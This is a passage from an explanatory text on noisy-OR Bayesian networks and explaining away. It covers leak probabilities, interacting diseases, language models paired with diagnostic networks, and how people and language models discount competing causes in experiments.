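If the modeller sets the leak for fever at 0.001 instead of 0.05, a fever raises the probability of D1 to 0.82 instead of 0.57. The error becomes much larger once a test rules out D1. The probability of D2 should then be 0.27, but the model gives 0.95 because it assigns almost no probability to other causes of the fever. A leak that is too high has the opposite effect. At 0.3, a fever raises the probability of D1 only to 0.23.

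A correct leak makes up for a missing cause of a single effect, as shown earlier, but it works less well when a missing disease causes several findings. Suppose D1 and an unlisted disease, D3, each cause both fever and cough with probability 0.8. D1 has a prior of 0.10 and D3 a prior of 0.05, and each symptom also has a 0.05 chance of arising from something else. The example leaves out D2 for simplicity. To allow for D3, the modeller raises each leak to 0.088, which gives the right probability for each symptom separately.

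If the patient has both symptoms, however, the model gives D1 a probability of 0.91, when it should be 0.68. The model treats the two leaks as independent, but a single case of D3 would produce both symptoms. A modeller who sees the same group of unexplained symptoms in many patients therefore has a reason to add a disease instead of raising the leak probabilities.

Language models have a related weakness when the right answer is missing. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models chose one of the remaining answers 55% to 81% of the time. Safety instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Choosing the best listed answer when none is right resembles diagnosis with a leak of zero, although the experiment didn't involve patients with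 several diseases.

### Diseases that are related or interact

QMR-DT treats diseases as independent, although some diseases cause others. Suppose that 40% of patients with D2 also have D1, while the overall rates stay at 2% for D2 and 10% for D1. A fever then raises the probability of D1 to 0.60, and establishing D2 lowers it to 0.42. A model that assumes independence would instead lower it to 0.11, which might lead a doctor to abandon a diagnosis that still has a 42% chance of being correct. Heckerman acknowledged that Quickscore could not easily accommodate related diseases, because it relies on handling diseases one at a time.

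A noisy-OR is also unsuitable for diseases that reinforce each other, as flammable material and an ignition source do in starting a fire. Suppose fever has probability 0.05 with neither disease, 0.1 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, perhaps because each disease weakens a different defence. With the original priors, a fever raises the probability of D1 to 0.20, and confirming D2 raises it further, to 0.50. A noisy-OR that fits the figures for each disease alone would give fever a probability of only 0.15 with both diseases. In that model, confirming D2 would lower the probability of D1 from 0.18 to 0.14 instead of raising it.

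Causes can also undermine each other. *A generic qualitative characterization of independence of causal influence* (van Gerven, Lucas and van der Weide, 2008) describes two drugs for a serious illness. Either drug can save the patient, but the combination is fatal if both take effect. An ill patient's probability of survival is 0.10 without treatment, 0.37 with the first drug, 0.64 with the second and 0.568 with both. The product synergy is 0.568 × 0.10 − 0.37 × 0.64, or −0.18. The paper describes this synergy as positive, but the negative sign means that if the patient survived, learning that one drug was given makes the other less likely. If the patient survived and was given the second drug, the probability of the first falls below its prior, as the probability of a fire did when someone had tampered with the alarm.

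Van Gerven and colleagues show how to choose a different rule for combining causes when a noisy-OR doesn't fit. For example, a noisy-AND requires every cause to be present, and modellers have used one to represent the joint effect of antibiotics on the bacteria that cause a type of pneumonia. Such rules still need only one number per cause, but the modeller has to know how the causes interact.

### Language models paired with diagnostic networks

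A language model can interview a patient in ordinary language while a separate probabilistic model tracks how likely each diagnosis is. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) combines a small language model with a noisy-OR network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms. A larger language model builds the network from patient notes and medical websites. During the interview, the small model identifies the patient's symptoms and the network updates its probabilities. The small model then uses these probabilities to choose questions and rank the diagnoses.

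The system was tested on 882 synthetic patients and scored by the position of the main diagnosis in its list. The score is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over patients. Adding the network raised the score of a language model with 4 billion parameters from 0.45 to 0.55. The gain was about the same for patients who also had another condition (0.48 to 0.59) as for those who didn't (0.43 to 0.53). The score of a much stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

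These results do not show that the system can find several diseases at once. Its network allows them, but its calculations assume that only one is active. They also set every symptom's leak, the probability that it appears without a modeled cause, at 0.001, so they treat any symptom of a second disease that the first does not cause as a coincidence.

Suppose our patient has the fever, the rash and also jaundice, which only D2 causes, with probability 0.7. If all three leaks are 0.001, the full noisy-OR gives D1 a probability of 0.99 and D2 0.95, while the one-disease formula gives D1 0.82 and D2 0.18. The one-disease formula would badly mislead a doctor deciding whether to treat D2, but a score based on rank would not detect the difference, because both calculations rank D1 first and D2 second.

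Saley and colleagues found that the network's probabilities were overconfident, and they improved them by flattening the distribution. Flattening lowers the leading disease's probability, but it cannot make two diseases probable at once, because the probabilities still add up to 1.

The network's omissions also lowered scores. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.21 when the network's final list included the true diagnosis and fell by 0.17 when it did not. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gain was only 0.05 and the loss was 0.23. In another test on the same patients, replacing the automatically generated links between diseases and symptoms with links derived from a million cases raised the small model's score from 0.54 to 0.67. Improving the probabilities as well raised it only to 0.70. A missing link has the same effect as a missing cause, because the network can then attribute the symptom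 only to the leak or another disease.

Always asking the question with the highest expected information did not reliably help. With the same language model, this method scored 0.46, compared with 0.55 when the model chose its own questions using the network's probabilities. Saley and colleagues attribute this to the method looking only one step ahead in the interview. Another possible reason is that it calculated entropy with the one-disease formula, which can undervalue questions about a second condition.

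*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks more strictly. The language model only translates between the patient and a Bayesian program, which selects every question by expected information and declines to diagnose if no disease reaches a set threshold. This system outperformed language models working alone, but it too assumes a single disease. For our patient, strong evidence for both D1 and D2 could keep either from reaching the threshold, so the program might decline to diagnose someone who almost certainly has both. Kesmen and colleagues note that a noisy-OR could replace the one-disease calculation. Testing that change would require scoring the whole set of diseases, as *CLIMB* does for language models without such a program.

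## How well people and language models discount causes

Psychologists use Bayesian networks to calculate how far people should lower their belief in one cause after learning of another. They usually describe two causes and a common effect, each either true or false, and ask people how likely one of the three is given what is known about the others. Researchers have recently begun asking language models the same questions.

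### The usual experiment

Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published a typical experiment of this kind in 2017. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes its materials. Forty-eight undergraduates learned about causal systems in sociology, economics or the weather. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Rehder and Waldmann chose topics that students knew little about and reversed some of the relationships, so that other participants read that urbanisation causes low mobility. A diagram stayed on the screen while participants answered eleven questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

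| Question | Correct pattern | People's answers |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the effect, given the causes? | rises with each cause | rose with each cause |
| How likely is one cause, given the other, with the effect unknown? | no change | higher if the other cause was present |
| The same, with the effect present | lower if the other cause is present | slightly lower |
| The same, with the effect absent | no change, in a noisy-OR | no discounting |

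Because participants did not learn the priors or the strength of either cause, the experiment can show whether their answers moved in the right direction, but it cannot by itself show whether they moved far enough.

### Two measures of discounting

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measure discounting with an explaining-away score:

EA = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

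When an effect has occurred, the explaining-away score is the probability of one cause if the other is absent, minus its probability if the other is present. A score of zero or less means there is no explaining away.

The definition used so far in this discussion of competing causes instead starts from the probability given the effect alone. P(C₁ | E) is a weighted average of the two probabilities in the score, so

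P(C₁ | E) − P(C₁ | E, C₂) = P(not C₂ | E) × EA

The score is therefore larger than the drop. When the robot is wet, rain has probability 0.79 without coffee and 0.64 with it, so the score is 0.15. The drop is only 0.06, which is how much learning about the coffee lowers the probability of rain. For a fire when the alarm sounds, the score is 0.98 and the drop is 0.36.

The two measures always agree on the direction if the probabilities are coherent, but people's answers often aren't. Someone might raise the probability of a cause after learning that its rival is absent, but not change it after learning that the rival is present. Their score would be positive even though they never explained anything away in the original sense.

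### How much people discount

Rehder and Waldmann's participants had an explaining-away score of about 0.1. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a review of research in both fields, reports that other studies also usually find weak discounting. People generally lower their belief in the other cause, but by less than a Bayesian network would.

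The review describes a 1995 experiment in which Michael Morris and Richard Larrick showed people an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. There was a 50% chance that the author had chosen which side to take, and otherwise the side was assigned at random. Participants rightly became much less confident that the author supported Castro when they learned that the side had been assigned. For example, if 20% of authors support Castro and those with a choice write what they believe, the essay raises the probability that its author supports him to 43%, and learning that the side was assigned returns it to 20%.

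To test whether people discount enough, an experiment has to state the priors. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018) did this in *Explaining away* with two coins, a setup much like Pearl's coins and detector. The coins land in separate rooms, and a light bulb turns on if at least one shows heads. One group of participants had fair coins, and another had coins that landed heads with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the second coin landed heads.

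| What is known | Fair coins: correct | Fair coins: average answer | Biased coins: correct | Biased coins: average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bulb is on | 67 | 52 | 36 | 43 |
| the bulb is on and the first coin is heads | 50 | 53 | 10 | 32 |
| the bulb is on and the first coin is tails | 100 | 77 | 100 | 78 |

With fair coins, the explaining-away score was 0.24 instead of 0.50, so by that measure people discounted about half as much as they should have. Compared with their answers when they knew only that the bulb was lit, they did not discount at all. Their average answer of 53 after seeing heads was nearly right, however. Their mistake was failing to raise the probability from 50 to 67 when the bulb lit up, which left no increase to reverse once they saw heads.

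With biased coins, people lowered the probability by 11 points when the correct drop was 26. Some of that shortfall may come from misreading the problem. Only 47% of this group repeated both priors correctly, and many seem to have confused the probability of heads with the probability of tails.

Two more groups, which brought the total to 197 people, reasoned about three coins and two bulbs, with the middle coin wired to both bulbs. If both bulbs are on, heads on the first coin makes heads on the middle coin less likely, and so makes heads on the third coin more likely, just as the dog's bark made Harry's cold more likely. Only 4% of one group and 8% of the other answered all the questions about this chain correctly, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

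### Do people think the causes go together?

*Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) lists three errors that people make by the standard of a Bayesian network. They discount too little, make cautious inferences in general, and treat variables as related when the network makes them independent. Rehder and Waldmann's participants made the third error when they rated one cause as more likely because the other was present, before they knew anything about the effect.

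This error could produce weak discounting by itself, even in someone who reasons correctly from their beliefs. Suppose someone mistakenly believes that each fair coin lands heads 70% of the time when the other does. For that person, the correct drop after seeing the first coin is 7 points instead of 17.

People may have good reasons to suspect a connection between real causes. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which improves fitness and causes weight loss. According to the diagram, someone who knows whether a person jogs should learn nothing about that person's weight from their fitness. But cycling also affects both, so a participant who thinks of cycling will give an answer that looks like an error.

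*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) tests a different account, in which people estimate probabilities by imagining a few examples. They start from a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, then change one variable at a time. If they stop early, they imagine too many cases like these. The paper's data concern two effects of one cause, but the same process would weaken discounting, because someone judging urbanisation and religion would imagine too many societies with both causes and the effect.

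Neither account fits the coin experiment well. In all four groups, at least 81% of participants correctly answered every question about whether the coins were independent, and they still discounted too little.

### Do people assume that causes interact, or miss small changes?

In *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence* (2020), Cruz, Hahn and colleagues suggest two further reasons. People may assume that causes strengthen each other's effects, as flammable material and an ignition source do. They may also overlook a change in probability that is too small to matter to them.

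The experiment used a fictional disease, Ling fever, carried by three types of mosquito. Each type had a 70% chance of having bitten a given person, and a bite infected the person with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the type. Nothing else caused the fever. A rash appeared in 90% of people with the fever and 10% of those without it. The 37 participants said whether learning about one bite made another bite less likely, equally likely or more likely.

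| Known first | Learned next | Correct answer in a noisy-OR, with average change | Less likely | The same | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fever | bite | less likely (4 points) | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| fever | no bite | more likely (16 points) | 1% | 32% | 66% |
| rash | bite | less likely (5 points) | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| rash | no bite | more likely (11 points) | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| no fever | bite | the same | 42% | 50% | 8% |
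| no fever | no bite | the same | 32% | 43% | 24% |
| no rash | bite | more likely (4 points) | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| no rash | no bite | less likely (4 points) | 27% | 53% | 20% |

Most participants noticed the changes of more than 10 percentage points and missed those of about 4. In both cases that involved explaining away, the correct change was small. In a person with the fever, a bite from the most infectious mosquito lowers the probability of a bite from the next only from 0.75 to 0.71, because both bites were likely to begin with. Ruling out the first bite raises the probability of the second to 0.95. An experimenter who used only common causes could easily conclude that people fail to discount, even though the correct discount in such cases is very small.

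But size cannot be the whole explanation. In the coin experiment, the correct drop was 17 points with fair coins, yet people's average answer did not fall. Size also doesn't explain the answers when there was no rash. In that case, a bite makes the fever more likely, and so makes other bites more likely, but 54% of participants chose the opposite answer. Cruz and colleagues compare this to the trouble people have with double negatives.

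The rows without fever offer the clearest test of whether people think the causes interact. If mosquito bites strengthened each other's effects, then in a person without fever, one bite would make another less likely, and the absence of a bite would make another more likely. On the first question, 42% of participants gave the answer that fits interaction, but on the second only 24% did, fewer than chose either alternative. Some participants may have assumed an interaction, but that assumption doesn't explain the answers as a whole. Two coins in separate rooms also seem unlikely to strengthen each other's effect on a bulb.

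### Do people read probabilities as fixed tendencies?

Liefgreen and colleagues suspected that their participants understood "the probability of heads" as the coin's propensity, meaning its tendency to land heads. A fair coin has the same propensity whether or not a bulb is lit, so people who understood the question this way had no reason to change their answer. In the group with fair coins, 76% of people kept to their initial probabilities throughout, compared with between 32% and 49% in the other groups.

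This explanation accounts for an error that the others don't explain. If the bulb is on and the first coin shows tails, the second coin must show heads, yet participants gave heads an average probability of only 77%. Missing an interaction or overlooking a change of a few points can't produce that error. Morris and Larrick's participants, who discounted fairly well, were judging what one particular author believed, which is harder to mistake for a fixed tendency.

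Participants may also have answered 50% because they divided 100% between the two coins, as if only one could have landed heads. Some participants with biased coins seem to have done this. They correctly said that the lit bulb made heads more likely, but then gave each coin 50%, or gave one 66% and the other 33%. With fair coins, this method gives 50% each, which looks the same as failing to update. The two explanations are easier to distinguish when heads is very likely. If the priors were 90% and 80%, someone dividing 100% between the coins would lower both probabilities when the bulb lit up, while someone thinking of propensities would leave them unchanged. *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away* (Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, returns to both explanations.

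The way people learn the probabilities may also affect how well they discount. Rehder and Waldmann found that people who had seen examples of the system discounted better than those who had only read a description. Rottman and Hastie (2015) studied the same question in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, and in their later experiments people who had learned from examples still discounted too little. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, hurrying doesn't seem to cause the weak discounting, and they know of no single account that fits all the findings.

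### Language models on the same questions

In 2025, Dettki and colleagues asked four models, all now long out of date, the questions that Rehder and Waldmann had asked students. GPT-4o discounted most, followed by Claude 3 Opus, and both discounted more than the students had. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro wrongly rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. They also treated the causes as related before knowing about the effect, and did so more strongly than people did.

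Dettki and colleagues then looked for the Bayesian network that best matched each set of answers. The formula for the effect's probability was

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + b)))

where each C is 1 if the cause is present and −1 if it is absent, the w's are the strengths of the causes, and b allows for everything else. The table turns the average fitted values, for the version with two equally strong causes, into probabilities. The last column shows the explaining-away score that such a network would have.

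| | Effect with neither cause | With one | With both | Score implied by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

People gave the effect a fair chance of occurring without either cause, whereas GPT-4o gave it almost none. That alone would make GPT-4o discount more. But people's score, about 0.1, was also lower than the 0.18 of the network that best matched their answers. This suggests that they discounted too little even by their own assumptions, although averages may not describe any individual. With this formula, two causes that each promote the effect always compete, so no choice of positive strengths could reproduce the reversed answers of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and the networks fitted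 those two models worst.

In February 2026, Dettki and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 20 models. In some versions of the questions, they replaced words such as "urbanisation" with random strings of characters. In others, they added irrelevant text or asked the model to reason step by step before giving a number.

Most models had a higher explaining-away score than people. When the effect was unknown, most also gave one cause the same probability whatever they were told about the other. Step-by-step reasoning raised many models' scores. Irrelevant text lowered the scores of many, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, answered almost identically in all eight combinations, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much more consistent when it reasoned first. The study had no human answers for the versions with random strings or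 irrelevant text, so it can't show whether people would have been distracted too.

The models also relied more heavily than people on the causes in the description. Dettki and colleagues fitted a noisy-OR to each set of answers and subtracted the leak from the average strength of the two causes. The result is 1 if each cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1, and most models scored higher than people.

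### Writing down the graph first

To discount a cause, a reasoner must first recognise that two causes share an effect. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. They told language models which variables were correlated and which were independent, then asked whether a causal claim must be true, such as that two variables have a common effect. The model first filled in a form with the arrows of the causal graph, marking any whose direction the data left open, and then used the completed form to answer.

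Writing out a graph before answering raised Qwen3.5-27B's F-measure to 86.5, from 77.5 with a single prompt that explained the same method. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 85.4 to 88.6. Qwen3.5-27B did worse when it wrote the analysis as ordinary prose before answering, so the extra step alone was not enough. The model also used the graph it had written. When Sun and colleagues hid the question's data and substituted a graph that reversed the correct answer, the model changed its answer in 90% of cases.

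On a subset of the questions, supplying correct graphs removed most of the remaining mistakes, mainly where the model had failed to produce a graph. An explicit graph could therefore help a model notice that fire and tampering both lead to the alarm. But these questions involve no probabilities, and without the alarm's conditional probability table, a graph doesn't determine whether to discount a fire or by how much.

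### When strong discounting is a mistake

A higher explaining-away score isn't necessarily better, because the correct score depends on the priors, the causal strengths and the leak. Rehder and Waldmann's questions leave all three to the reader. Suppose each cause has a prior of 0.5. If each always produces the effect and nothing else does, the correct score is 0.50. If each works half the time and the leak is 0.3, the correct score is 0.12, about what people gave. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't specify whether to allow for unmentioned causes, which may explain part of the gap between people and models. From experience, people might reasonably expect social mobility to have causes other than urbanisation and religion.

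However, the score for a cause should not exceed 1 minus that cause's prior, because in a noisy-OR with independent causes, learning of one cause never pushes the other below its prior, and no probability can exceed 1. With priors of 0.5, a model with a score of 0.8 is discounting too much, whatever strengths and leak it assumes. Rehder and Waldmann also asked about each cause when the effect was unknown, so their questions can reveal this error. A model that rates a cause at 50 in that case, but at 20 when told that the effect and the other cause are present, is treating compatible causes as if they excluded each other.

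Because the score is the difference between two probabilities, it can also be correct when both probabilities are wrong. If two causes with priors of 0.5 always produce the effect and nothing else does, the probability of one cause given the effect is 1 when the other is absent and 0.5 when it is present, so the correct score is 0.50. A model that answered 0.5 and 0 would get the same score.

For the patient with a fever, the probability of D1 is 0.64 if they don't have D2 and 0.11 if they do. The correct score is the difference between the unrounded probabilities, which is 0.54. A model that lowered the probability of D1 to 0 on learning that the patient has D2 would score 0.64. The higher score would make it appear better at explaining away, although it would be making the same mistake as a model that allows only one disease.
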